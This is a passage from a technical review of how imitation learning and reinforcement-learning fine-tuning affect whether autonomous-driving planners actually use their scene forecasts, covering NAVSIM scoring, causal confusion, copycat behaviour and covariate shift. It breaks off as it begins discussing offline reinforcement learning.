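# Imitation Learning and Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning for Driving Planners: How Strongly the Planned Path Depends on the Predicted Scene

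## How planners learn to drive, and what it means for a plan to depend on a forecast

A driving planner is the part of an automated vehicle's software that sets the vehicle's path for the next few seconds. Most recent planners are neural networks that learn from recordings of human driving, and many also predict how the surrounding traffic will move. The planned path should depend on that prediction. For example, if a car in the next lane is about to move into the vehicle's lane, the vehicle should slow down early. Trained planners do not always use their predictions this way. Some researchers think this is because of the training method, and that a planner trained only to imitate human drivers uses its predictions less than one also trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores for the paths it proposes.

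### What a planner does and how it learns

The ego vehicle is the vehicle the system controls. Planners differ in their inputs. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which the planner receives up to 1.5 seconds of images from eight cameras and scans from laser range sensors, along with the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration and a route command of left, straight or right. Other planners start from a list of tracked objects and a detailed lane map instead of raw sensor data. The output is usually a path, a series of future positions and headings, which a separate controller converts into steering and acceleration.

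Planning a path for the ego vehicle looks much like predicting the path of any other car. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) points out two differences. A planner has a known destination, whereas a predictor must infer where other drivers are heading. A planner must also choose a single path that stays stable as the vehicle follows it and replans from wherever it ends up.

The simplest way to train a planner is behaviour cloning, which is supervised training to reproduce what a human driver did. Write $o$ for everything the planner receives, $\tau$ for a path, and $\pi_\theta(\tau \mid o)$ for the probability that a planner with parameters $\theta$ gives to that path. With $N$ recorded examples, each pairing an input $o_i$ with the path $\tau_i^{*}$ that the human drove, training minimises

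$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i^{*} \mid o_i).$$

A planner that outputs one path instead of a distribution can be trained to minimise the squared distance between its waypoints and the recorded ones. This is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the recorded path if the errors are assumed to be Gaussian with fixed variance. Some planners build the path step by step from a fixed vocabulary of small manoeuvres, much as a language model builds text from word fragments. Their loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities they assign to the recorded manoeuvre at each step.

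The recorded path is the only target in this formula. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a recorded path is one driver's response to one situation and need not be the best response. A plain distance loss also doesn't measure the consequences of an error. A path half a metre to the left of the recorded one gets the same penalty as a path half a metre to the right, even if a parked truck stands on the right.

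Reward fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning to further train a behaviour-cloned planner on scores for safety, progress or comfort. Paths that score well become more probable, including paths that no human drove in the recordings.

### Forecasts, and where they enter the plan

A scene forecast is the model's prediction of how the surroundings will change. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a probability distribution over the states of the scene during the next few seconds, which the model computes from its observations of the last few. It is a distribution because people are hard to predict. For example, a driver waiting at a junction may pull out or stay.

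Most systems forecast a path for each car, cyclist and pedestrian, a format that is compact and easy to read. Occupancy maps divide a top-down view of the ground into cells and mark which ones will be occupied. Some models predict future camera images or laser scans, which keeps the detail but takes far more computation and often leaves individual objects unmarked. Others predict only latent features, the vectors of numbers that a network passes between its layers. The format affects how experimenters can test a forecast's influence on the plan. They can move a predicted path into the ego vehicle's lane, but a latent vector has no explicit path to move, so tests tend to be cruder, such as blanking the vector or swapping in one from another scene.

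Designers connect forecast and plan in three usual ways. The traditional order is to forecast first and plan second. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, describe a planner called DIPP, which predicts the paths $Y$ of the surrounding road users along with a rough ego plan, and then refines the plan by solving

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u} \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert \omega_i\, c_i(u, Y) \rVert^2 .$$

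Here $u$ is the sequence of control inputs, the $c_i$ are costs for discomfort, speeding, closeness to others and the like, and the $\omega_i$ are their weights. The forecast enters the plan explicitly, through the closeness cost. *DriveFuture* (2026) follows the same order with latent features, and notes that a wrong forecast may mislead the plan. A forecast that ignores how others will react to the ego vehicle can also make the plan overcautious. DTPP, another planner in the study by Distelzweig and colleagues, therefore generates a tree of ego paths, forecasts the others' response to each, and ranks the results with a learned cost.

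A model can also predict both together. In GameFormer, a third planner in that study, one network outputs futures for all road users including the ego vehicle, then revises each in the light of the others over several rounds. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey of robotics models that predict future states, describe the general case as one joint distribution over future observations $o'$ and actions $a$. By the chain rule it splits into

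$$p(o', a \mid o) = p(o' \mid o)\; p(a \mid o, o').$$

The last factor, $p(a \mid o, o')$, determines how much the plan depends on the forecast. If a network learns $p(a \mid o, o') = p(a \mid o)$, its forecast and plan may both be accurate, but the forecast has no influence on the plan. Predicting the two jointly therefore allows the plan to depend on the forecast but does not guarantee it.

The remaining option is to use the forecast only as a training target. *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (2024) trains a network to predict future features from its present features and the ego path, an extra task that improves those features. Guan and colleagues distinguish these training-only tasks from interfaces still used when the vehicle drives, and urge authors to report which kind they use. A training-only forecast may still improve the plan, since features that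 help predict motion probably also help the planner plan around it. But the deployed planner has no forecast output for an experimenter to change.

### Wiring, sensitivity and benefit

Coupling is the extent to which the plan depends on the scene forecast. Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, and a car 15 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 10 metres per second and is about to cut in. If it does, and the ego vehicle holds its speed, the gap closes at 5 metres per second and the two collide after three seconds. A typical plan covers those three seconds, so a good forecast could prevent the crash.

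A plan can depend on a forecast only if some connection in the network carries the prediction, such as "this car will change lanes", to the part that outputs the ego path. An architecture diagram shows whether this connection exists. The connection doesn't guarantee that the planner uses the forecast, because the same part of the network nearly always receives camera features or object positions as well. The planner may brake because the other car's indicator is flashing and make no use of the forecast.

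Sensitivity means that the plan changes when only the forecast changes. To test this for the cut-in, the experimenter keeps the images, map, speed and route command fixed, replaces the forecast $F$, in which the car stays in its lane, with a forecast $F'$, in which it cuts in, and compares the plans $\pi(o, F)$ and $\pi(o, F')$. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar experiment. It uses a linear read-out to recover the predicted positions of surrounding vehicles from a planner's internal features, shifts those features until the read-out places a vehicle on the ego path, and checks whether the plan avoids that vehicle.

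The change must also improve the driving, a property called benefit. A planner that accelerates when the forecast shows the cut-in is sensitive to the forecast, but accelerating helps only if it gets the car clear in time. Distelzweig and colleagues show a case in which more accurate predictions made the plan worse. At a simulated intersection with a pedestrian crossing, DTPP avoided the pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate predictions, but planned a path that hit the pedestrian when it was given the true future movements.

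*ForeDrive* (2026) kept a trained planner unchanged and altered only the latent forecast it received. Replacing the forecast with features from the actual future raised the driving score by only 0.2 points. The paper's explanation is that the planner had trained on predicted features, so the true ones were unfamiliar. A small gain from a perfect forecast can therefore mean that the planner makes little use of forecasts or that it has adapted to flawed ones. An unchanged score is also weaker evidence that the planner ignores the forecast than an unchanged path is, because two different paths through the same scene can get the same score.

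### How benchmarks score a plan

Open-loop scoring compares a plan with a recording of a human driving, and the planner never controls the car. A bad plan therefore doesn't affect what the planner sees next, because every frame shows the road from where the human drove. The usual measure is the average distance in metres between the planned positions and those the human reached. Much of this work uses *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, recorded from cars carrying six cameras, five radars and a laser scanner. Its makers designed it for detecting and tracking objects, and others later adopted it for planning.

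In closed-loop scoring, a simulator executes the plan, moves the ego vehicle, and runs the planner again from the new position, so mistakes can accumulate. The best-known example built on real recordings is nuPlan. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In nuPlan's non-reactive setting, other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. In its reactive setting, cars adjust their speed to whatever is ahead of them by a fixed rule, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording. The reactive cars also keep to the centre of their lanes, so a planner would normally meet a sudden cut-in like the one above only in replayed traffic.

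NAVSIM lies between open and closed loop. The simulator runs the planner once per scene and commits the ego vehicle to the resulting path for four seconds, while all other road users replay the recording. It then scores what would have happened instead of the distance to the human path. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

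Each part lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the total by 100. NC, no collisions, falls to 0 if the ego vehicle causes a crash with another road user, or to 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the vehicle leaves the road. A 0 on either NC or DAC makes the score for the whole scene 0. TTC, time to collision, drops from 1 to 0 if at any moment the vehicle would soon hit something by continuing straight at constant speed. C, comfort, compares acceleration and jerk with fixed limits. EP, ego progress, is the distance the vehicle covers along the route divided by the distance a strong rule-based planner could safely cover.

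Human drivers get a PDMS of 94.8 on the standard test set. They score 100 for collisions, road-keeping and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress, which gives (5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9) / 12. They lose points almost entirely because they drive less briskly than the rule-based reference, so a planner can outscore them by making more progress. The test set has about 12,000 samples, chosen for difficulty. It excludes scenes where holding speed and heading scored above 80, which lowered that strategy's score from 79 to 22. A high PDMS does not always mean good closed-loop driving, because the test includes neither other road users' reactions nor the build-up of errors.

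*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of that gap with a second version of the benchmark. It adds a second stage in which the planner is also tested on artificial camera views, rendered in advance, from places where the ego vehicle might have ended up after four seconds. Views closer to the end of the planner's own first path get more weight, and one that starts half a metre away gets about 29 per cent of the weight of one that starts exactly there. The other cars react in this version. The extended score, EPDMS, adds traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and another comfort term. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in nuPlan's closed-loop score, against 70 per cent for a single stage.

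### The claim about imitation and coupling

*DAP* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that alternates between predicting a top-down map of the scene and predicting the ego vehicle's next action. According to the paper, imitation alone fits the human paths well but leaves only "weak coupling" between the plan and the predicted scene. Fine-tuning by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards on a fixed set of recordings, is said to strengthen that coupling. The paper supports this with a higher PDMS after fine-tuning, but reports no test that changes only the forecast. It also lists its PDMS results under closed-loop evaluation, although NAVSIM's simulator queries the planner only once per scene.

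A higher driving score is not in itself a measure of coupling, and the cut-in shows why. Suppose the neighbouring car moves over in one scene out of five. Holding speed earns 100 when the car stays in its lane and 0 when it cuts in. Easing off costs, say, a fifth of the progress score when the car stays, which leaves 91.7. When the car cuts in, easing off costs nothing, because the reference planner has to slow down too. The average scores of three imaginary planners are then:

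| Planner | Car stays (4 in 5) | Car cuts in (1 in 5) | Average PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds speed | 100 | 0 | 80.0 |
| Always eases off | 91.7 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Follows an accurate forecast | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Neither planner uses a forecast, yet fine-tuning that turned the first into the second would raise its score by 13 points, twice what the second could still gain from a perfect forecast. A reward for keeping clear of obstacles could well have that effect, since general caution helps in many scenes. The score can also stay flat while the coupling between plan and forecast grows, if the planner begins to follow forecasts that are often wrong.

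## Why copying an expert gives little reason to use a forecast

After behaviour cloning, the plan could depend very little on the forecast because the loss doesn't account for danger, most recorded driving is easy to predict without a forecast, or some inputs correlate with the expert's action without causing it. These causes need different remedies, several of which don't involve rewards.

### Equal loss, unequal risk

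Suppose a human driver passes a car parked on the right with 0.4 metres to spare. One candidate path runs 0.5 metres to the left of the human's and another runs 0.5 metres to the right, so both have a squared error of 0.25 square metres. The left path clears the parked car by 0.9 metres, but the right path overlaps it by 0.1 metres and causes a crash.

Suppose a clearance reward equals the gap to the nearest obstacle in metres, limited to between 0 and 1. The left path scores 0.9 and the right path 0. Computing the gap requires the position of the parked car, which is part of the scene and does not appear in the imitation loss. The human's path scores only 0.4, so this reward alone would push the ego vehicle away from the parked car and towards oncoming traffic. Designers therefore add terms for lane position or closeness to the expert. Ye and colleagues, who made the claim about weak coupling,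 use a similar pair of paths to explain why their planner, DAP, needs rewards.

DAP chooses among discrete actions, so its loss depends on the probability of the recorded action rather than on a distance, but the same ambiguity arises. If the planner gives the recorded action a probability of 0.7, its loss is −log 0.7, or about 0.36, whether the remaining 0.3 goes to a safe action or to one that hits the parked car.

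*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in emergency braking. Squared error penalises a path that runs ahead of the human's as much as one that lags equally far behind, although the first may hit the car in front and the second is usually safe.

A planner that copied the human exactly would avoid the parked car, as the human did, but planners make errors, and the loss affects which errors they make. Suppose the planner's sideways errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the planner aims at the human's path, 21 per cent of its paths hit the parked car. If it aims 0.3 metres further left, only 8 per cent do, but the average squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.34 square metres. Training on squared error therefore moves the planner's aim back towards the human's path, where collisions are more likely.

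*ReCogDrive* (2025) reports that a diffusion planner, which produces a path by removing noise in steps, closely matched expert paths after imitation training but still often collided or left the road. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a loss on absolute distance is only weakly sensitive to road edges, and that the planner sometimes placed waypoints slightly off the road.

Reinforcement learning is one of several remedies. The DRIFT planner adds a penalty to the ordinary imitation loss for waypoints near or beyond the road edge. Shang and colleagues sample paths from the planner, pick the unsafe one closest to the human's, and train the planner to prefer a safe path over it. Their complete method reached a PDMS of 90.0, 1.9 points above the best planner trained by imitation. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) also trains the planner against paths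 close to the expert's that fail a safety check on recorded data.

None of these results shows that the plan depends more on a forecast. A planner that sees the parked car or a road edge can avoid it without a forecast, because neither moves. A forecast matters when the obstacle moves, for example when a car in the next lane cuts in. The ego vehicle's clearance three seconds later then depends on where that car will be, so a clearance reward computed over those three seconds favours a planner that anticipates the cut-in.

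### Redundancy

In most frames of a recording, the ego vehicle's recent motion predicts what the human driver does next. On a clear road, for example, the driver holds speed and stays in lane. A forecast of other road users can lower the imitation loss only in interactive frames, where those road users change what the driver does.

Suppose 5 per cent of frames are interactive. In routine frames the planned path lies 0.3 metres from the human's, with or without a forecast. In interactive frames it lies 1 metre away without a forecast and 0.5 metres away with one. The average distance is then:

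- without a forecast: 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.335 metres
- with a forecast: 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.310 metres

The forecast halves the error in the frames where it matters, but it lowers the average error across all frames by only 2.5 centimetres, or about 7 per cent. The planner could lower the average by as much without a forecast, by following the human 2.6 centimetres more closely in routine frames.

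Information theory gives a more general form of the argument. Let $A$ be the expert's action, $M$ the recent motion of the ego vehicle, $F$ the forecast, and $K$ a label for whether the frame is interactive. The conditional mutual information $I(A;F \mid M,K)$ measures how much the forecast reduces uncertainty about the action when $M$ and $K$ are already known. With 5 per cent interactive frames,

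$$I(A;F \mid M,K) = 0.95\, I_{\text{routine}} + 0.05\, I_{\text{interactive}}.$$

If 5% of frames are interactive, and the forecast determines whether the human brakes or holds speed only in those frames, where both are equally likely, then it provides one bit of information about the action in each interactive frame and 0.05 bits per frame on average. The forecast and the action can still be strongly correlated. In steady traffic, for example, the forecast shows every car continuing to move and the human keeps driving too, but the ego vehicle's speed already predicts that.

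A planner also computes its forecast from the same observation $o$ that it uses to plan. If the forecast is a fixed function of $o$, then $I(A;F \mid o) = 0$, because the observation already contains all the information in the forecast. The forecast can still help by putting the relevant information into a form that a network of limited size can use more easily. But a capable network could extract the same information from the camera images and leave the forecast unused.

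*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of nuScenes scenes are straight driving, and *SilentWAM* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 82.4 per cent of clips. These figures are only a rough guide to how much of the data is routine, because cars cut in on straight roads, and a turn at an empty junction depends on the map and the route but not on other road users.

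Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring redundancy in *CausalDrive*. They trained a planner to predict how the ego vehicle would proceed on an empty road, and withheld the features that describe other road users. On NAVSIM, this planner scored 94.6 for avoiding collisions, against 98.2 for a baseline that used those features. The gap was much larger for time to collision, where it scored 70.7 against 94.7, and its PDMS was 78.7 against 88.1. Ignoring traffic therefore did not cause a crash in most of the test scenes, but in many of them it left the planner too close to another vehicle.

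Wei and colleagues then added a component that received the features of other road users, and trained it by imitation to predict the difference between the empty-road path and the human's path. The collision score rose to 98.3, time to collision to 95.7 and PDMS to 89.9. So imitation can teach a planner to respond to traffic, at least when the training target isolates the part of the path that the empty road does not explain. However, the experiment tested features of the surrounding vehicles and did not vary a forecast.

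The strength of the redundancy argument also depends on the loss. If the calculation above uses squared distances, the average falls by 28 per cent, from 0.136 to 0.098 square metres, because squaring gives more weight to large errors. A rare kind of frame can therefore strongly influence training if the planner does badly on it.

Zhao and colleagues' results illustrate this. They pretrained their planner to predict future video and then trained it by imitation. On nuScenes, pretraining reduced the average error from 0.34 to 0.27 metres on straight driving, from 1.80 to 0.40 on left turns and from 1.70 to 0.35 on right turns. Turns made up 17.6 per cent of the clips but accounted for about four fifths of the overall improvement. Turning is not the same as interacting, but any rare and difficult kind of frame can affect the average in this way.

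### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

A planner might leave a redundant forecast unused, and the input it uses instead may fail on the road because of causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings well, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network does not brake for a pedestrian. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard masked has to learn to brake for the pedestrian, and it drives well.

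In the paper's formal account, some parts of the observation $X$ cause the expert's action $A$, while others, called nuisance variables, are only correlated with it because the previous state and action influence both. Behaviour cloning learns $p(A \mid X)$, the action that accompanies an observation in the recordings. A planner that chooses its own actions needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the action the expert would take if someone set $X$ by hand. For example, switching the brake light on by hand would not make the expert brake. Replacing a planner's forecast while keeping everything else fixed is the same kind of intervention, performed on the planner instead of the expert.

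De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs of several simulated control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. In Pong, the network with the symbol predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the network without it, but played worse.

The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A planner that received its own past positions predicted recorded driving better than a planner without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989), but it averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied widely, but the planner without past positions also did better on distance driven and number of human interventions.

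A common form of causal confusion is the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light that turns green. In a 100-frame recording, a policy that copies the previous action is wrong only in the frame where the human starts to move, but when that policy drives, the car never moves. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs, both of which are true of driving.

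Wen and colleagues measured how much imitators copy past actions on six simulated robots by training a network to predict each action from the previous nine. On all six, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error for the imitator was about one-eighth of that for the expert. The more predictable the imitator's actions were relative to the expert's, the worse it tended to perform, and some imitators never moved from their starting position.

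*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) distinguishes this problem from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data. A copycat does well on unseen recordings too, but still brakes late or not at all for a pedestrian. Leaving past actions out of the inputs doesn't necessarily help, because imitators commonly recover them from successive images (*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, 2021).

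The copycat problem affects the frames in which a forecast would be most useful. The human driver holds speed before a cut-in, and once braking starts, the deceleration predicts more braking. Only the start of braking requires anticipation, so a planner that simply continues its recent motion gets only those few frames wrong.

Later work found signs of the same reliance in driving planners. When Tang and colleagues set the speed input of a planner called VAD-tiny to zero, its average error on nuScenes rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. This shows that the planner relies heavily on speed, but a good planner would also do badly with a false speed reading, since a car at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres in three seconds. In a recorded cut-in, VAD-tiny's attention, the weights a network places on its inputs, fell mostly on the ego vehicle's past path instead of the car cutting in, and the planner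 did not slow down in time. This result is more relevant to coupling, but it comes from a single scene, and attention weights are an uncertain guide to what determines a network's output.

Tang and colleagues also describe a confusion that involves other road users. If cars ahead brake mostly at junctions in the training data, the planner may learn to slow down at junctions. It would then slow at empty junctions and react late to braking cars elsewhere. Their remedy keeps the imitation loss unchanged and adds modules that subtract the part of each feature that the typical context predicts. With zero speed, the modified planner's error was 4.80 metres, which is still large but lower than VAD-tiny's. In the same cut-in, the modified planner attended to the other car and slowed down. Changing which inputs a planner relies on therefore does not require training on rewards.

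Researchers disagree about the source of the problem. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of it to the training target, because human paths vary with driving style and control errors that nothing in the scene explains. It replaces the human path with the lane centreline where possible, and penalises ego paths that overlap the predicted positions of other road users. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead argues that common driving dominates the recordings, which leaves imitation-trained planners not sensitive enough to collisions, and proposes rewards as the remedy.

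*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work denied that causal confusion is a separate problem and attributed it to covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in training and those the policy's own driving creates. The 2026 paper concludes that the problem remains unsolved under either name, since nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another.

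### Why predicting the scene does not force the planner to use it

Planners that predict the scene and the path together, as DAP does, might seem to avoid these problems. DAP's imitation training minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{path}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} + \lambda_{\text{scene}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{scene}}.$$

A better forecast lowers the scene loss whether or not the forecast affects the path, but it lowers the path loss only if it helps the planner match the human, and redundancy limits how much it can help. Ye and colleagues write that joint prediction mainly reduces imitation errors and doesn't resolve the choice between paths equally close to the human's.

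DAP's training includes one incentive to use the scene prediction. Early in training, the action prediction receives the true future map, which contains facts that nobody could have known in advance, such as whether a waiting driver pulled out. Using that map lowers the path loss. Training gradually replaces the true map with the model's own predictions, which contain no such facts, so the incentive weakens.

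A robotics experiment shows that joint prediction can help even when the actions do not use the forecast. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict future video and robot actions together, but blocked the connection from the future video to the actions. The model succeeded in 91.8 per cent of trials on a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks. Versions that generated the future alongside or before the actions succeeded in 90.6 and 91.3 per cent respectively, and a version without the video training in 83.8 per cent. The benefit came from learning to predict, probably because it improved the features that the actions share. A forecast may matter more when conditions differ from training, where *MoWAM* (2026) suggests that generating the future at test time can still add information.

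*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the benefit of predictive training depends on the training objective, on which parts of the network can access which others, and on what the model still computes when it acts. Sharing parameters between prediction and action is not enough.

The SilentWAM planner offers some evidence that imitation can give a planner a reason to use a forecast. It uses the network's internal features for future video frames without generating the images. Zhao and colleagues trained it by imitation alone, with and without access to those features. The difference was negligible on NAVSIM (a PDMS of 91.1 against 90.9), but on nuScenes access to the features reduced the average error from 0.41 to 0.31 metres and the collision rate from 0.18 to 0.06 per cent. However, imitation training also changes these features to suit path prediction, so by the end they may no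 longer represent a forecast.

### What better imitation would and would not change

With unlimited recordings and a loss that fits the whole distribution of human paths, behaviour cloning converges on $p(\tau \mid o)$, the probability that a human would drive path $\tau$ given observation $o$. If humans slow down when a neighbouring car is about to cut in, the planner will too, however rare cut-ins are.

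Such a loss also addresses much of the argument about unequal risk. Suppose half the drivers pass a stopped van on the left and half on the right. The path that minimises squared error runs through the middle and hits the van. A planner that fits the distribution gives probability to passing on either side and almost none to colliding paths, because humans almost never drive them. In practice, planners can fall well short of this ideal. The diffusion planner in ReCogDrive can represent many different paths but still produces collisions.

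More data removes copycat behaviour more easily than causal confusion. A copycat is wrong whenever the human starts or stops braking, so recordings with many such moments penalise it. But the brake light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. If the light and the braking coincide in every frame, more ordinary driving data cannot separate them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a similar case, in which copying an input solves the imitation problem exactly.

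Behaviour cloning on ordinary recordings therefore tends to produce weak coupling, but the method does not make it inevitable. Even perfect imitation would determine only which plan follows from which observation, so a planner could anticipate the cut-in from camera features and never use its forecast.

The same is true of a planner trained on rewards, because the best-scoring plan is also a function of the observation. But rewards change how much each frame counts in training. PDMS gives no credit for following the human 2.6 centimetres more closely in routine frames, and it scores a scene zero if the ego vehicle causes a crash with another road user. A planner trained on PDMS therefore benefits more from anticipating traffic, whether through its forecast or its camera features.

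## How errors grow, and what learning from rewards on recordings can correct

The standard theoretical objection to behaviour cloning is covariate shift, in which a planner's small errors can carry it into situations that its training never covered. Rewards computed on recordings do little to correct this problem, but they can give a planner an incentive to use information about other road users.

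### From one mistake to many

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the cost of a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, such as a cost of 1 whenever the policy's action differs from the expert's. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability per step that the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ departs from the expert $\pi^*$ in the situations the expert meets.

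Until its first mistake, the cloned policy meets the same situations as the expert. The probability that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most $T\epsilon$, the sum of the probabilities over all steps. After a mistake it may reach a situation that the recordings do not contain. There $\epsilon$ no longer limits its error rate, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every later step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps. With $J$ for the expected total cost,

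$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 80$, which is eight seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, a policy that stayed in the expert's situations would make 80 × 0.001 = 0.08 mistakes on average. If the policy can leave those situations, the upper bound on that average is 80² × 0.001 = 6.4. A policy reaches this bound if it errs on the first step in 8 per cent of drives, never recovers in those drives, and makes no other mistakes. If the initial errors are instead spread evenly across the steps, and the policy still never recovers, the average is about 3.2.

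Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a simple case of this kind of growth, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it reads the correct previous item, but in use it reads its own previous prediction. The formula they give yields 3.1 expected mistakes for the same $\epsilon$ and $T$, because a wrong prediction leads to more wrong ones until a second error happens to reverse it. A planner that continues its own last action has a similar problem.

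The squared growth is a worst case, and several conditions prevent it. One is that the expert can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues show that if a policy has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that its own driving creates, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the car has drifted ten centimetres, the expert steers back within a few steps, so $u$ is small. With $u = 5$ the bound is 0.4. If the mistake leads to a crash, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$.

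Error growth also depends on the data. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, point out that if the network can represent the expert's policy, enough recordings drive $\epsilon$ to zero, so no errors compound. They found that common imitation benchmarks are of this easy kind and that plain behaviour cloning solves them. If the network cannot represent the expert's policy, the outcome depends on whether experts sometimes visit the situations that the planner will reach. If the planner meets no situation more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, the extra cost is at most $TCu\epsilon$, which for $C = 10$ and $u = 1$ is 0.8 instead of 6.4.

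Training can also directly limit the chance that a policy leaves the expert's situations, instead of limiting its error at each step. Suppose a designer chooses among $M$ policies, one of which is the expert's own, and training picks one that matched the expert at every step of $n$ recorded drives. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a share $p$ of drives would match all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 99 per cent confidence, the chosen policy therefore has a $p$ below $\ln(100M)/n$, which does not depend on the number of steps $T$. For a million candidate policies and 100,000 drives, $p$ is below about 0.00018. The extra cost is at most $pT$, or 0.015 over 80 steps and 0.15 over 800, so it grows with the length of the drive and not with its square. If the only cost is a crash, which can happen once per drive, the extra cost doesn't grow with length at all. Driving satisfies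 these assumptions only roughly, since human drivers vary and react to things that the sensors miss.

For the remaining cases, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts with a policy cloned from expert drives. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, and repeats the cycle. The data come to include situations caused by the policy's own mistakes and show how to recover from them. If the expert can recover quickly from mistakes, the extra cost then grows in proportion to $T$.

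*From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) notes that this procedure can't be used with driving recordings, because nobody can ask the recorded driver about a situation that never arose. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) uses the recording as a substitute for the expert, without any rewards. During training, the ego vehicle follows the model's predicted path for a short time, and the model then predicts again from the position it has reached. The target remains the path that the human drove, so the loss teaches the model to steer back. On nuScenes, with a new prediction every half second, this training cut collisions from 3.95 to 3.08 per cent and departures from the road by 67 per cent.

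### Two separate faults

Covariate shift concerns the situations a planner meets, and weak coupling concerns the inputs it uses in them. Replacing the forecast reveals weak coupling on recorded frames, without the planner driving. A planner can follow its forecast closely and still drift out of its lane, or ignore its forecast and keep its lane perfectly until a car cuts in.

Weak coupling can make covariate shift worse. In the cut-in described earlier, the other car is 15 metres ahead and 5 metres per second slower. A planner that acts on the forecast at once can match its speed by decelerating at 0.8 metres per second squared, but one that waits two seconds has only 5 metres left and must decelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared. Human drivers rarely let the gap shrink that far, so the late planner has to brake hard in a situation with few examples in the recordings.

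Covariate shift can also make a forecast less useful. The forecasting part of the network usually learns from the same recordings, so its predictions, and any plan that depends on them, are likely to be worse when the car is in a position the human driver never reached. If training includes such situations, the planner may learn to rely on the forecast less.

Spencer and colleagues go further and treat causal confusion as another form of covariate shift. When a copycat planner brakes by mistake, that braking becomes an input to its next decision, and it keeps braking. If the planner observes every relevant variable, they attribute the error to limited data or to a network that cannot represent the expert. This account fits the copycat planner well, but not a planner that ignores a redundant forecast, since more data would not lead that planner to use it.

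### Learning a critic from recordings

Offline reinforcement learning uses the same recordings but attaches a reward to each step. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes its central difficulty as answering "what if" questions. To drive better than the people in the recordings, a planner must do something they did not do, and the recordings don't show what would have happened.

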